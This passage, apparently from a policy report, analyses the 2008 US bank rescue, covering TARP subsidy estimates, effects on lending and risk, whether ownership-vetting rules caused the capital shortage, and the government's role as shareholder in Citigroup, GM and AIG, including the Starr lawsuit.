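Flanagan and Purnanandam's *TARP Subsidy Bank Dataset* later estimated the subsidy to each bank from what investors actually earned. As their summary for the Cato Institute explains, 20 of the largest recipients already had publicly traded preferred stock with the same claim on the bank as the government's. The Treasury earned 11% a year on its investments in these banks, while holders of the comparable stock earned 39% over the same periods. The Treasury did worse in 19 of the 20 cases. Flanagan and Purnanandam used a broad index of preferred stock for the remaining banks, and they put the total subsidy at $54 billion.

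The 39% probably overstates what the Treasury should have charged. Investors who bought bank securities in late October 2008 did very well because the banking system survived, which nobody could count on at the time. Part of the 39% was good luck, and part may have been the result of the rescue itself. The Panel's valuation avoids the problem of luck because it uses prices from the time of the deals, but neither method fully removes the effect of the rescue. The Congressional Research Service, in *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis*, accepts that a private investor's terms are the right test of an economic profit, but questions what those terms would have been when private credit markets were not working.

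Paying too much may still have been worthwhile. Veronesi and Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's Gift*, measured how the value of the largest recipients' shares and debt changed around the announcement. They estimated that the rescue, which also included a government guarantee of new bank debt, raised that value by about $130 billion and cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion. The net gain of $86 billion to $109 billion came from a lower risk of bankruptcy. Much of it went to the banks' bondholders, as the theory of debt overhang predicts. The estimate excludes any benefit to the rest of the economy and the harm from leading banks to expect another rescue.

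### Whether banks lent more

Paulson said getting banks to lend was the "whole purpose" of the programme. More capital makes lending possible but does not ensure it. If the bank with $10 billion of risk-weighted assets starts with $1 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 10%. The Treasury's $300 million raises the ratio to 13%. The bank can then add $3 billion of ordinary business loans and return to 10%, or it can lend no more than before and be safer. A bank that expects heavy losses has good reason to keep the extra capital as a buffer.

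The program's effect on lending is hard to measure because regulators favoured healthier applicants, which might have lent more anyway. Li (2013), in *TARP Funds Distribution and Bank Loan Supply*, dealt with this by using banks' political and regulatory connections, which affected their chances of getting money but arguably not their customers' demand for loans. Among banks with below-median capital ratios, the investments raised the supply of loans by about 6.4% a year. On average, recipients used about a third of the new capital to support lending and kept the rest as a cushion.

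*TARP from the Banks' Perspective* is more pessimistic. It draws on banks' earnings calls with investors. Many banks mentioned using the money to make loans, but their loan growth was well below what their earlier capital ratios predicted. This was true even of banks that had said they would lend more.

The two results are compatible. Li examines whether recipients lent more than they would have without the money, while the study of conference calls is about whether they lent as much as their capital allowed. If banks kept two-thirds of the new capital as a cushion, the first would be true and the second false. In their review, *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, Calomiris and Khan (2015) also conclude that recipients increased their supply of loans.

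There is some evidence that the extra lending helped the wider economy. *Did Saving Wall Street Really Save Main Street* (2015) compared changes in local economies with more or less exposure to the programme. More exposure led to more net job creation and fewer business and personal bankruptcies, apparently because banks lent more against commercial property. A comparison between places cannot capture benefits that reached the whole country, such as an end to the panic.

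### Whether banks took more risk

Government capital could make a bank more careful, because the bank has more of its own money to lose, or less careful, because it expects another rescue. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, collected data by hand on banks' applications and their outcomes, which let them compare approved banks with other applicants. Approved banks moved towards riskier loans and securities, yet their capital ratios improved.

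Both can happen because risk weights are crude. Loans to a sound company and a shaky one may carry the same weight, so a bank can replace the first with the second, earn more interest and report the same capital ratio.

Li, by contrast, found little evidence that recipients made worse loans than other banks. Bank size may explain part of the disagreement. *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking* (Black and Hazelwood, 2013) used the risk ratings that banks gave their new business loans and found that, compared with banks outside the programme, large recipients made riskier loans and small recipients made safer ones. An average that counts every bank equally can therefore hide an increase in risk at the few large banks that held most of the government's money.

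## Whether owner vetting caused the bank capital shortage of 2008

The Treasury put $205 billion into American banks while federal rules made it hard for a private equity fund to own a large share of a bank. Whether the rules created the need for that money depends on who would have bought bank shares without those rules. The evidence on this is fairly good for the largest banks but limited for small ones.

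### Signs that the rules kept money out

Lawyers who advised investors in 2008 thought the rules mattered. Olshan's *Federal Reserve Issues Policy Statement Relaxing Longstanding Rules Regarding Minority Shareholder Investments* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, said private equity firms and hedge funds had "largely steered clear" of sizable minority stakes in banks. Comizio, Douglas and Kaplan (2008) called the old limits "antiquated" in *Federal Reserve Board Modifies Long-Standing Minority Investment Guidance*. The Federal Reserve seems to have agreed that the rules were keeping some capital out of banks, because it relaxed them on 22 September, 22 days before the Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program (CPP).

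These lawyers knew the investors well, but they also earned fees for advising on the rules. They were more likely to hear from a fund that wanted to invest in a bank and feared the Federal Reserve than from one that thought banks were a bad investment.

Private equity did not rush into banks after the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules on 22 September, but this is weak evidence that the rules had not been keeping it out. Three weeks is a short time to inspect a large bank's loans and negotiate a price. The relaxation may also have left the rules that mattered most unchanged. *Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* (2008) cites a memo in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell doubted that much new money would follow, because the Federal Reserve had left two questions open. The first was whether it would treat several funds that each bought a small stake in the same bank, known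 as a "club" deal, as one large owner. The second was whether a private equity firm could hold a bank in a separate "silo" fund without subjecting its other companies to bank regulation.

### Five weeks of panic

The relaxation also came at about the worst possible moment to test it.

| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 September | The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with a 79.9% ownership claim on each |
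| 15 September | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 16 September | The Federal Reserve rescues AIG, and the government gets rights to about 80% of its shares |
| 20 September | The Treasury asks Congress for $700 billion |
| 22 September | The Federal Reserve relaxes its control policy, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies |
| 23 September | Berkshire Hathaway agrees to invest in Goldman Sachs |
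| 25 September | Regulators seize Washington Mutual |
| 29 September | The House rejects the rescue bill |
| 3 October | Congress passes a revised bill |
| 13 October | Nine large banks accept government capital, and Mitsubishi completes its investment in Morgan Stanley |
| 14 October | The Treasury announces the CPP, and a federal guarantee of new bank debt begins |

Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury economist at the time, records that the Dow Jones share index fell 18% in the week after the bill passed. The extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans, a common measure of distrust, rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. Nobody needs the Federal Reserve's approval to buy a hundred bank shares or to lend to a bank for a month, so the ownership rules did not affect most of the people pulling out.

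Investors had begun to leave bank shares long before the panic. According to Money and Banking's *Financial crisis the endgame*, an index of large US bank shares had lost more than 40% by the end of August 2008. Calomiris and Khan attribute the deepening crisis to investors gradually learning how many bad mortgages the banks held.

Several private equity investors did buy into banks in 2008, and their experience gave other shareholders little reassurance. Vetting may still have contributed to the flight of ordinary shareholders by keeping other expert investors away. A private equity fund can send a team to examine a bank's loans, so its decision to invest might have reassured everyone else.

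### Private deals under the old rules

Banks had little trouble finding capital when the crisis began. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, write that financial institutions raised more than $83 billion of equity in the second half of 2007, over 20% more than a year earlier. Citigroup, which was subject to the Federal Reserve's control rules, agreed to take about $17 billion from government investment funds in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Kuwait between November 2007 and January 2008. Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley also raised billions abroad, but those rules did not then apply to them because they were investment banks.

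Private equity followed in April 2008, when the buyout firm TPG led a $7 billion investment in Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan. Cleary Gottlieb's *TPG in Leading $7 Billion WaMu Recapitalization* (2008) gives TPG's part as $2 billion, in common stock, convertible preferred stock and warrants, with the other $5 billion coming from existing shareholders. The Washington Times (2008) reported that TPG would hold less than 25% of the shares. TPG's founding partner joined the board, according to CFO, and the investors paid $8.75 a share, a third below the market price.

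They lost almost everything within six months. Regulators seized Washington Mutual on 25 September and sold its deposits and loans to JPMorgan Chase. Private Debt Investor's *TPG loses remaining $1.3bn stake in WaMu collapse* counts the loss among the largest publicly disclosed in private equity. Any fund considering an investment in a bank that autumn had just seen this happen. The seizure came three days after the Federal Reserve made such investments easier.

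Washington Mutual is imperfect evidence about the Federal Reserve's rules, because savings and loans had their own regulator and their own law on control. National City, a Cleveland bank holding company, is a better case. It also raised $7 billion in April 2008, of which the private equity firm Corsair supplied $985 million, according to Willkie (2008). Other investors supplied the remaining 86%, so the bank could raise that much without anyone taking control.

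The money did not save National City, which agreed on 24 October to sell itself to PNC, a larger bank, for $2.23 a share. American Banker's *Treasury Lends Hand to Nat City-PNC Deal* describes National City as having ample capital but little prospect of a profit in the following year. When PNC revalued National City's assets at what they would sell for, the bank's capital fell below the regulatory minimum, and PNC used $7.6 billion from the Treasury to cover the shortfall. Corsair may have escaped the loss, since an unnamed source quoted in Private Equity International's *PNC to buy Corsair-backed National City for $5.2bn* expected a clause in its contract to compensate it in full.

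### Private deals during the panic

Berkshire Hathaway did not need control of Goldman Sachs to invest $5 billion in it. Berkshire received preferred stock and warrants to buy common stock at $115 a share. Exercising the warrants would have given it roughly a tenth of the firm. Goldman Sachs also sold $5 billion of shares to the public that week. It bought back the preferred stock in 2011 for $5.5 billion and settled the warrants in 2013 with shares worth about $2 billion.

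Mitsubishi had planned to take part of its $9 billion stake in Morgan Stanley as common stock. Morgan Stanley's share price then collapsed, and Mitsubishi insisted on preferred stock paying 10%, most of it convertible. It converted those shares to common stock in 2011 and still owns more than a fifth of the company. Vetting was a smaller burden for Mitsubishi than for a buyout fund, because Mitsubishi already owned an American bank and the Federal Reserve already supervised it.

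Both investors asked for a high fixed income and protection against losses. If ownership rules had been their main worry, they would have had no reason to demand such generous terms on shares without votes.

### Why officials bought equity

The officials who designed the CPP considered an early version in which the government would have matched whatever capital a bank raised privately. Jester and colleagues say the officials dropped the idea because the public equity markets were "essentially closed for even the strongest banking institutions". Swagel writes that banks were "neither able nor willing" to raise private capital on the terms available.

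Paulson had been urging large banks to raise more capital since 2007, but most refused because new shares would dilute existing shareholders and might make the banks look weak. Changing the rules on who could buy bank shares would not have helped banks that did not want to sell them.

Officials also had reasons to buy equity that had little to do with a lack of private investors. Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new equity would support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on mortgages would buy only a dollar's worth of them. Officials made the terms generous so that healthy banks would accept, including banks that had never tried to sell shares privately.

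Neither account names the ownership rules as a cause of the capital shortage. This is only moderate evidence against the vetting explanation, because the authors were defending an unpopular programme and their department did not administer those rules.

### The spring of 2009

By February 2009 the government had put money into hundreds of banks, but investors still did not trust them. Clark, Kabaker and Sachs (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 2*, recall estimates that American financial institutions might lose up to $2 trillion. Investors also feared that the government would change course and wipe out anyone who had just bought bank shares. Clark and colleagues, who worked on the response at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, set out to reduce both fears. They left the rules on control unchanged, so the next few months are the closest thing to a test of whether owner vetting caused the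 shortage.

The first step was a stress test of the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets. According to Ross, Rhee and Metrick's *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, each bank estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under two economic scenarios, and regulators checked the estimates. In the harsher scenario, unemployment would average 10.3% in 2010, and house prices would fall 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010. Banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over the two years, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920.

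After those losses, a bank still had to have common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6% on a broader measure of capital that included preferred stock. Most of the banks had enough capital in total, partly because the Treasury had bought so much of their preferred stock, but they were short of common equity, which takes losses first.

Regulators published the results for each bank on 7 May, although they normally keep examinations secret. Nine of the 19 banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, needed no more capital, and the other ten needed about $75 billion in total.

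| Bank | Capital still to find, in billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 | 45% |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 | 18% |
| GMAC | 11.5 | 15% |
| Citigroup | 5.5 | 7% |
| Regions Financial | 2.5 | 3% |
| SunTrust | 2.2 | 3% |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 | 2% |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 | 2% |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 | 1% |
| PNC | 0.6 | 1% |

The second step was the Capital Assistance Program. A bank had six months to raise the money privately, and the Treasury would supply any shortfall. Harris and Patel list the terms in *Table Showing the Similarities and Differences Between TARP CPP & CAP*. The Treasury would buy preferred stock paying 9% a year. The bank could convert this into common stock, and it would convert automatically after seven years. The conversion price was 10% below the bank's average share price over the 20 trading days to 9 February 2009.

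Fixing the price in advance limited how much private shareholders could lose to dilution. Suppose a bank had 100 million shares, an average price of $10 before 9 February and a need for $450 million. At the backstop's price of $9, the government would get 50 million new shares, and the old shareholders would keep 67% of the bank. If the share price fell to $3 and the bank had to sell at that price, it would issue 150 million shares, and the old shareholders would keep only 40%. An investor who bought at $3 in March knew that the backstop ruled out a sale at that price.

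The same terms gave banks a reason to avoid the backstop. Once this bank's share price recovered to $12, it could raise the $450 million by selling 37.5 million shares, leaving its old shareholders with 73% of the bank. It would also avoid having to pay the 9% dividend, cap its own dividends at one cent a quarter and publish monthly reports on its lending.

Nine of the ten banks met their targets without the government backstop, the Capital Assistance Program. The tenth, GMAC, which financed car purchases, got more public money through a separate programme for the car industry. Nobody applied to the Capital Assistance Program, and it closed on 9 November 2009. Ross and colleagues report that the tested banks had added over $150 billion of capital by September 2010.

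Some of that came from exchanges of existing securities. In February 2009 the Treasury agreed to convert up to $25 billion of its Citigroup preferred stock into common stock at $3.25 a share if private holders converted an equal amount. Citigroup's remaining need was small largely because of this deal, which made the government a large common shareholder.

But much of the money was new and came mainly from investors who had never needed approval. Wells Fargo raised about $8.6 billion in a public share sale the day after the results. Clark and colleagues had expected demand from mutual funds that held fewer bank shares than usual and from traders who had bet on falling prices and would have to buy shares to close their bets. These investors had been just as free to buy in October, so vetting cannot explain why they stayed away then or why they came back.

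The episode therefore distinguishes the effect of vetting from that of fear fairly well, at least for the largest banks, but it does not show which remedy ended the fear. The stress test, the backstop and the government's promise not to let a large bank fail came within weeks of each other. The guarantee of bank debt was already in place, the Federal Reserve was supporting other credit markets, and Congress had passed a large spending bill. Share prices were also much lower than in October, so buyers had more to gain. Jester and colleagues argue that the banks could not have raised the private money if the CPP had not already supplied capital.

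### Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland

Britain vetted bank owners differently. An investor who wanted 10% or more of a British bank needed the regulator's approval, but the law did not require banking and commerce to be separate. In October 2008 the British government told its large banks to raise capital and offered to supply it.

To avoid state ownership, Barclays announced on 31 October that it would raise up to £7.3 billion, including £5.8 billion from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Part of the deal paid investors 14% a year, while the government charged other banks 12% on its preference shares. Barclays was evidently willing to pay more to avoid the conditions on public money, which included limits on dividends and bonuses. The largest investor, Sheikh Mansour of Abu Dhabi, stood to own about 16% of the bank. American rules would have made a stake of that size harder, since even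 the relaxed policy generally limited investors to less than 15% of the votes.

Barclays agreed to pay Qatari investors £322 million in fees around its two capital raisings of 2008 and did not properly disclose them. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office charged the bank and four former executives. Judges dismissed the charges against the bank in 2018, and all four executives had been acquitted by February 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority still fined Barclays £40 million in November 2024 over the disclosures. A bank desperate for capital may hide what it is paying its investors, and checking who those investors are may not reveal this.

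Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was under the same rules. Its shareholders had put in £12 billion in June 2008. When it offered them another £15 billion of shares that autumn, they bought 0.24% of them, because the shares were trading below the offer price. The government bought the rest, which left it owning about 58% of the bank. Its economic interest later rose to 84%, after it had put in £45.5 billion in total. The government sold its last shares in the bank, by then called NatWest, in May 2025, and got back about £10.5 billion less than it had paid.

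Almost none of the RBS shareholders who refused to invest would have needed approval to do so. Barclays could raise private money under the same law in the same month, while RBS could not, most likely because RBS had much larger losses to come. Two banks are a small sample, but the comparison agrees with the American evidence from 2009.

### How much vetting could explain

The rules are most restrictive when a bank needs a lot of money relative to its value. Under the old American rules, a passive investor could hold just under 10% of a bank, so three investors could have supplied $25 billion to a bank worth $100 billion after raising it. A bank worth $60 million after raising $30 million would have needed at least six investors, each paying to examine its loans for a stake of less than $6 million. One fund might have been willing to supply the full $30 million, but it would have owned half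 the bank and become a bank holding company.

Small banks also had fewer alternatives, because many had no listed shares to sell to the public. But investors' fear of losses mattered for them too. In May 2009, a group of private equity firms put $900 million into BankUnited, a failed Florida savings bank, after federal regulators agreed to bear much of the loss on its old loans.

A large bank can end up in the same position if its share price falls far enough. By October 2008, anyone rescuing National City would have had to buy most of it, which the rules made nearly impossible for private equity firms. The bank still found a private buyer, PNC, because PNC was already a bank holding company. Vetting may have lowered the price by keeping other bidders away, but PNC then needed Treasury money to cover National City's losses, and any other buyer would have faced the same losses.

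Vetting probably explains very little of the shortage at the biggest banks. The 25 largest recipients took almost 90% of the CPP's money, leaving a little over $20 billion for the rest. Some of the smaller banks took the money because it was cheap, and some had losses that no investor would have taken on. Even if vetting was responsible for half of the $20 billion, which is a generous guess, that is about 5% of the programme. The share could be higher if many funds would have bought small banks outright.

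## How the US government used its power as a shareholder after 2008

By the middle of 2009, the US government owned shares in hundreds of banks, two carmakers and the insurer AIG. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) lists four principles that the Obama administration set out that spring for managing these stakes. The government would be a "reluctant shareholder" and sell as soon as was practical. It could set conditions before it invested. It would stay out of day-to-day decisions and put no government employees on boards. Where it had votes, it would use them only on core matters, such as the choice of directors and large transactions.

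The right to set conditions in advance mattered most, because a government that replaces the chief executive and approves the business plan before it gets its shares has little need to interfere afterwards.

| Firm | Government's largest stake | Directors named by the government, June 2010 | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPP banks generally | Preferred stock without ordinary votes | None, unless a bank missed six dividends | Gain of $21.9 billion on the whole programme |
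| Citigroup | 33.6% of the common stock | None of 15 | Gain of about $6.9 billion on the common stock |
| General Motors | 60.8% of the common stock | 10 of 13 | Loss of $10.5 billion |
| AIG | About 92% of the common stock in 2011, up from 79.9% at first | 2 of 13 | Gain of $22.7 billion |

The government's share of board seats did not match the size of its stake. At Chrysler, it named three of the nine directors while owning 9.9% of the company. Its involvement depended more on whether it was also the firm's lender. GAO found that the Treasury had little or no involvement in the activities of Bank of America and Citigroup, where it was only an investor. At AIG, Chrysler and General Motors (GM), which also owed the government money, it demanded some mix of restructuring, regular financial reports and closer contact with staff.

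Pay was an exception, because Congress had limited it by law at every firm that took money from the crisis fund. A Treasury official known as the special master reviewed pay at the firms that had received the most help. In October 2009 he cut cash pay for the top employees of seven companies by about 90% on average. One of them was Bank of America, where the government held $45 billion of preferred stock with no ordinary voting rights. The bank bought that stock back in December.

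### Political connections and the choice of banks

The Capital Purchase Program gave the Treasury few votes, but officials still decided which banks could have cheap capital. In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2011) examined whether political connections affected those decisions. Regulators did not publish the applications, so Duchin and Sosyura searched company filings and press releases, and telephoned banks when those sources lacked the information. They left out the giant banks that received money when the program launched. Of the remaining 529 listed firms, 424 applied and regulators approved 337.

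A bank counted as politically connected if it had a director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator, had its headquarters in the district of a House member on one of two key finance subcommittees, had lobbied on banking issues, or had given money to the subcommittees' members. Regulators keep their ratings of banks secret, so Duchin and Sosyura built substitutes from public data on capital, bad loans, earnings and other measures of health. They then compared banks that looked similar on these measures.

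A connected director raised a bank's chance of approval by 9.1 percentage points, and a headquarters in the right district raised it by 6.3 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying, adjusted for the bank's size, added 7.6 points, and a similar increase in campaign contributions added 5.0. These are large effects in a programme that approved most applicants. Before adjusting for financial health, regulators turned down 23% of applicants without a connected director and 14% of those with one. A bank's size mattered more than any of the connections, which fits the programme's aim of protecting the financial system.

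Connected banks may have differed from the others in ways that the data missed. A bank that hires a former regulator may be better run, and one that lobbies may matter more to its state's economy. Duchin and Sosyura tested this by pairing each connected bank with an unconnected one of nearly the same size, and then with one of nearly the same size in the same state, and the effect remained.

A second test used connections that should not have helped a bank get approved: directors' ties that had lapsed before 2008, a location in a district whose representative had left the finance committee, lobbying of unrelated agencies, and donations to candidates who lost. If connections were only a sign of a good bank, these should have predicted approval too, but none did to a statistically significant degree.

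This is good evidence against any lasting difference between the two groups. It is weaker evidence against differences that arose during the crisis, as when a bank hired lobbyists because it already expected to qualify. The estimates for lobbying and contributions also depend on few banks, since only about 36 of the 529 lobbied on the relevant issues and about 27 made relevant contributions. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also found that politically engaged firms were more likely to get bailout money.

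Connected banks did worse after the programme began, which suggests that connections did not help officials identify sound banks. The quarterly stock returns of the most connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to those of the least connected 25%, and their profitability fell too. The two groups had performed about equally before. The Treasury's dividend rate was the same at every listed bank, so weak share prices hurt taxpayers mainly by making the warrants less valuable.

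Duchin and Sosyura also describe OneUnited, a Boston bank that received $12 million in December 2008, a few months after regulators had ordered it to change its lending practices. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the rescue law to help the bank. OneUnited missed all its dividends to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010.

### Treasury directors at banks that missed dividends

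*The carrot and the stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2024) studies how banks responded to the Treasury's right to appoint directors after six missed dividends, and what those directors changed. Of the 572 banks in the sample, 195 missed at least one dividend.

Many banks evidently found the money to avoid a sixth missed payment, which would have let the Treasury appoint directors to their boards. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone, 2023), a summary by one of the researchers, compares how many quarters banks spent at each number of missed payments. There were 3.4% fewer at five missed payments than at four, but 24% fewer at six than at five. If bank managers had not cared about the threat, the two drops would have been similar.

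The threat of Treasury-appointed directors also seems to have made banks hold more capital. After the Treasury announced in 2013 that it had stopped appointing directors, banks that had missed fewer than six payments, and so had still faced that threat, let their capital ratios fall.

The Treasury gained the right to appoint directors at 162 banks and used it at only 16. Mücke and colleagues compared these 16 with other CPP banks of similar size and capital. After the directors arrived, profits rose, bad loans fell as a share of all loans, chief executives' pay fell, and the banks manipulated their reported earnings less. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which makes it less likely that the 16 were already recovering.

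But the Treasury chose the 16 banks, and it may have chosen those where a new director could do the most good. Pezone accepts that the comparison cannot prove the directors caused the improvement. It does make it unlikely that they did serious harm, which a chief executive wary of government interference might have expected. The fall in pay suggests a more self-interested reason for executives to dislike the directors.

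### Citigroup

Citigroup took $45 billion from the crisis fund in 2008, and the government agreed to bear most of any very large losses on $301 billion of its assets. In return, the government received preferred stock without ordinary voting rights. At Citigroup's request, it swapped some of that stock for common stock in the summer of 2009. The swap made the government a voting shareholder, giving the Treasury about 7.7 billion common shares, or 33.6% of the bank.

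Under bank law, a private investor with a third of the votes would have been treated as controlling Citigroup and become a bank holding company. The Treasury made less use of its position. As part of the swap, Citigroup had agreed to a majority of independent directors. Eight of its 15 directors in mid-2010 had joined since November 2008, but the government had named none of them. According to Pezone, three of the six directors appointed under the agreement had worked in government or bank supervision.

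In December 2009, Citigroup bought back $20 billion of the government's other securities and ended the guarantee, under which the government had paid nothing. The Treasury sold its common shares between April and December 2010 for about $6.9 billion more than they had cost. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) counts another $6.6 billion in gains from the guarantee and the second of the two investments.

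Citigroup's chairman forced out its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, in October 2012. Pezone sees this as a result of the changes to the board and a warning to executives at other banks that still had government money. The number of banks where the Treasury could appoint directors then began to fall, and repayments sped up. The timing suggests a link, but the dividend on CPP stock was due to rise from late 2013, which alone gave banks a good reason to leave the program. By the time Pandit left, the government had also owned no Citigroup common stock for almost two years.

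### General Motors

The government made its most important decisions about GM before it owned any of the company. In December 2008 the Treasury gave GM and Chrysler emergency loans and told them to write restructuring plans. The loan terms required the companies to use their "best efforts" to reduce workers' pay to the level at foreign carmakers' American plants. GAO told Congress in December 2009 that the new administration had rejected both plans early that year as too timid. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resigned in March 2009 at the administration's request.

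GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. A new company took over the parts worth keeping, and the old shareholders lost their entire investment. The Treasury exchanged most of its loans for 60.8% of the new company's common stock and $2.1 billion of preferred stock. A health fund for retired workers, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old company's bondholders received the rest of the common stock. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* records that GM closed plants, cut its workforce and dropped three brands.

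All 13 of the new GM's directors had joined since the rescue began, and the government had named ten of them. With that board in place, the Treasury largely kept its promise to let GM's managers run the company. According to GAO, it even let GM choose when to sell shares to the public, and the Treasury decided only whether to sell some of its own shares at the same time.

The Treasury's promise did not bind Congress. GM planned to drop more than a thousand dealers, many of whom complained to their representatives. In December 2009 Congress gave the dealers a right to arbitration, and GM then offered to take several hundred of them back. Members of Congress also wrote to GM and Chrysler. A private owner with 60.8% of the shares would have faced some of this pressure, but members of Congress could not have argued that their voters owned the company.

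In November 2010 the Treasury sold about 412 million GM shares to the public at $33 each. Two years later GM itself bought another 200 million from the Treasury at $27.50, which was $2 above the market price. The Treasury agreed at the same time to lift some reporting requirements and a ban on corporate jets, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury kept the limits on executive pay. Those limits ended when the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013.

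The government lost $10.5 billion on GM, partly because it sold in haste. Selling the 200 million shares at $33 would have brought in another $1.1 billion. Most of the loss came from the rescue itself, because the Treasury had lent the old company more than the shares it received in the new one were worth.

### AIG

AIG needed money in September 2008 because it had in effect insured other firms against losses on mortgage securities, and those firms were demanding cash as the securities fell in value. Over one weekend the amount it needed rose from at most $18 billion to more than $75 billion. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017) describes what followed. On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered AIG an $85 billion loan in return for interest, fees and 79.9% of the company. AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, told the board that the Treasury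 Secretary would replace him as a condition of the loan. All but one of the directors thought the terms better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted.

Edward Liddy, the government's choice as chief executive, started two days later. Staff and advisers of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had already arrived to oversee AIG's business. The government had no binding agreement to receive shares until 22 September, and AIG did not issue them until 2009. The government therefore changed AIG's management as a lender, before it was a shareholder.

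The shares were voting preferred stock that could convert into common stock. An independent trust held them for the Treasury, and its trustees cast the votes. But AIG did not have enough authorised common stock for the conversion. Giving the government 79.9% would have taken about 12 billion new shares, and AIG had already issued 3 billion of the 5 billion its charter allowed.

At the annual meeting in June 2009, AIG asked shareholders to raise its limit of 5 billion common shares, but this needed the approval of the other common shareholders, who rejected it. Shareholders did approve a reverse split, which turned every 20 issued shares into one and left the limit unchanged. AIG now had about 150 million shares in issue, so the government needed only about 600 million new ones. Some shareholders later claimed that the split's real purpose was to make room for the government's shares. The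 trial judge found, and the appeal court agreed, that its main purpose was to lift AIG's share price, because the New York Stock Exchange was about to remove any stock trading below $1.

In January 2011 the government converted the preferred shares it had received through the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG into common stock. The Treasury also converted preferred stock it had bought with money from TARP, the crisis fund, which raised the government's stake to about 92%. By December 2012 the government had sold its entire stake, gaining at least $17.6 billion on the shares from the loan. AIG also repaid the loan, with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. CRS puts the government's total gain on AIG at $22.7 billion. TARP itself lost money on AIG because the most profitable shares, those from the loan, did not belong to it.

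### Starr's lawsuit over the AIG shares

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr. Starr and the more than 274,000 other shareholders who joined the case argued that the government had no right to demand 79.9% of AIG in return for a loan.

After a 37-day trial, the judge agreed that the government had committed an illegal exaction, meaning that it had taken property without legal authority (Wheeler, 2015, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*). The Federal Reserve had lent the money under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed it to make emergency loans, and another section let it set the interest rate. Neither section mentioned taking equity in the borrower. The Act also granted the "incidental powers" needed for banking, but Wheeler held that these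 could not add a separate power that Congress had not given. The Federal Reserve had never demanded equity from any other borrower in the 75-year history of such loans.

The government replied that AIG's board had agreed to the deal. Wheeler did not accept consent as a defence to an illegal exaction, and he thought the board had been at the government's mercy anyway. He also quoted an email that one of the New York Federal Reserve's outside lawyers wrote the day after the loan, saying the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

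Wheeler still awarded the shareholders no damages. They had to show what their shares would have been worth without the government's action, and he concluded that AIG would have gone bankrupt and left them with nothing. Starr had based its claim on AIG's share price of $3.31 on 24 September 2008, but the stock had that value largely because of the government's loan.

Whether AIG's old shareholders lost anything depends on what one assumes the government would have done otherwise. If the Federal Reserve had made the same loan without taking any shares, AIG would have survived and the old shareholders would have kept all of it. Wheeler instead assumed there would have been no loan at all. He was uneasy that, on this reasoning, a government that saves a firm from bankruptcy can impose almost any terms, lawful or not, without having to pay damages.

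Both sides appealed. In May 2017 the appeals court set aside the finding of an illegal exaction without deciding whether it was correct. Chief Judge Prost wrote for the court that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. When a company issues new shares for too little, it receives less than it should, and every existing share loses value in proportion. Any compensation would therefore go to the company. AIG's board had decided in January 2013 not to sue, a month after the government sold its last shares.

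Delaware law, which governs AIG, makes an exception when a controlling shareholder gets the company to issue shares to it too cheaply. Starr argued that the government had controlled AIG from the night of the loan. The court was willing to assume that the government had overwhelming bargaining power that night, but it did not count that as control. A controller has to be something like a majority shareholder or actually direct the company's business.

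This leaves shareholders with little protection when a government demands equity from a firm in trouble. The firm can sue, but it may still need the government's money or approval, and the government may have chosen the firm's directors.

The appeal judges' opinions also give the government some support on the question they left open, which was whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the AIG shares. A law that Congress passed within weeks of the AIG loan required the Federal Reserve to report any warrants or other equity it received for such loans, which suggests that Congress thought it could take them. Judge Wallach, in a separate opinion, would have held that section 13(3) did not forbid it. SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 March 2018. The courts have therefore never settled the question,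 and Intel's shareholders have since raised a similar one about the government's stake in their company.

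## Cases where a government refused a buyer and took a stake itself

Between 2017 and 2025, four governments took shares or special rights in five firms after foreign companies tried to buy into them. None of the firms was a bank, and none of the deals took place during a financial panic, so general fear among investors cannot explain the deals.

| Firm | Foreign buyer and its bid | How the government responded | What it received |
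|---|---|---|---|
| STX France, a shipyard | Fincantieri, €79.5 million for two-thirds (2017) | Used its right to buy the shares first | The whole yard |
| 50Hertz, a German power grid | State Grid of China, for 20% (2018) | Relied on the majority owner's right to buy first | 20% |
| Telefónica, a Spanish phone company | Saudi Telecom, €2.1 billion for 9.9% (2023) | Bought shares on the market, then approved the buyer | 10% |
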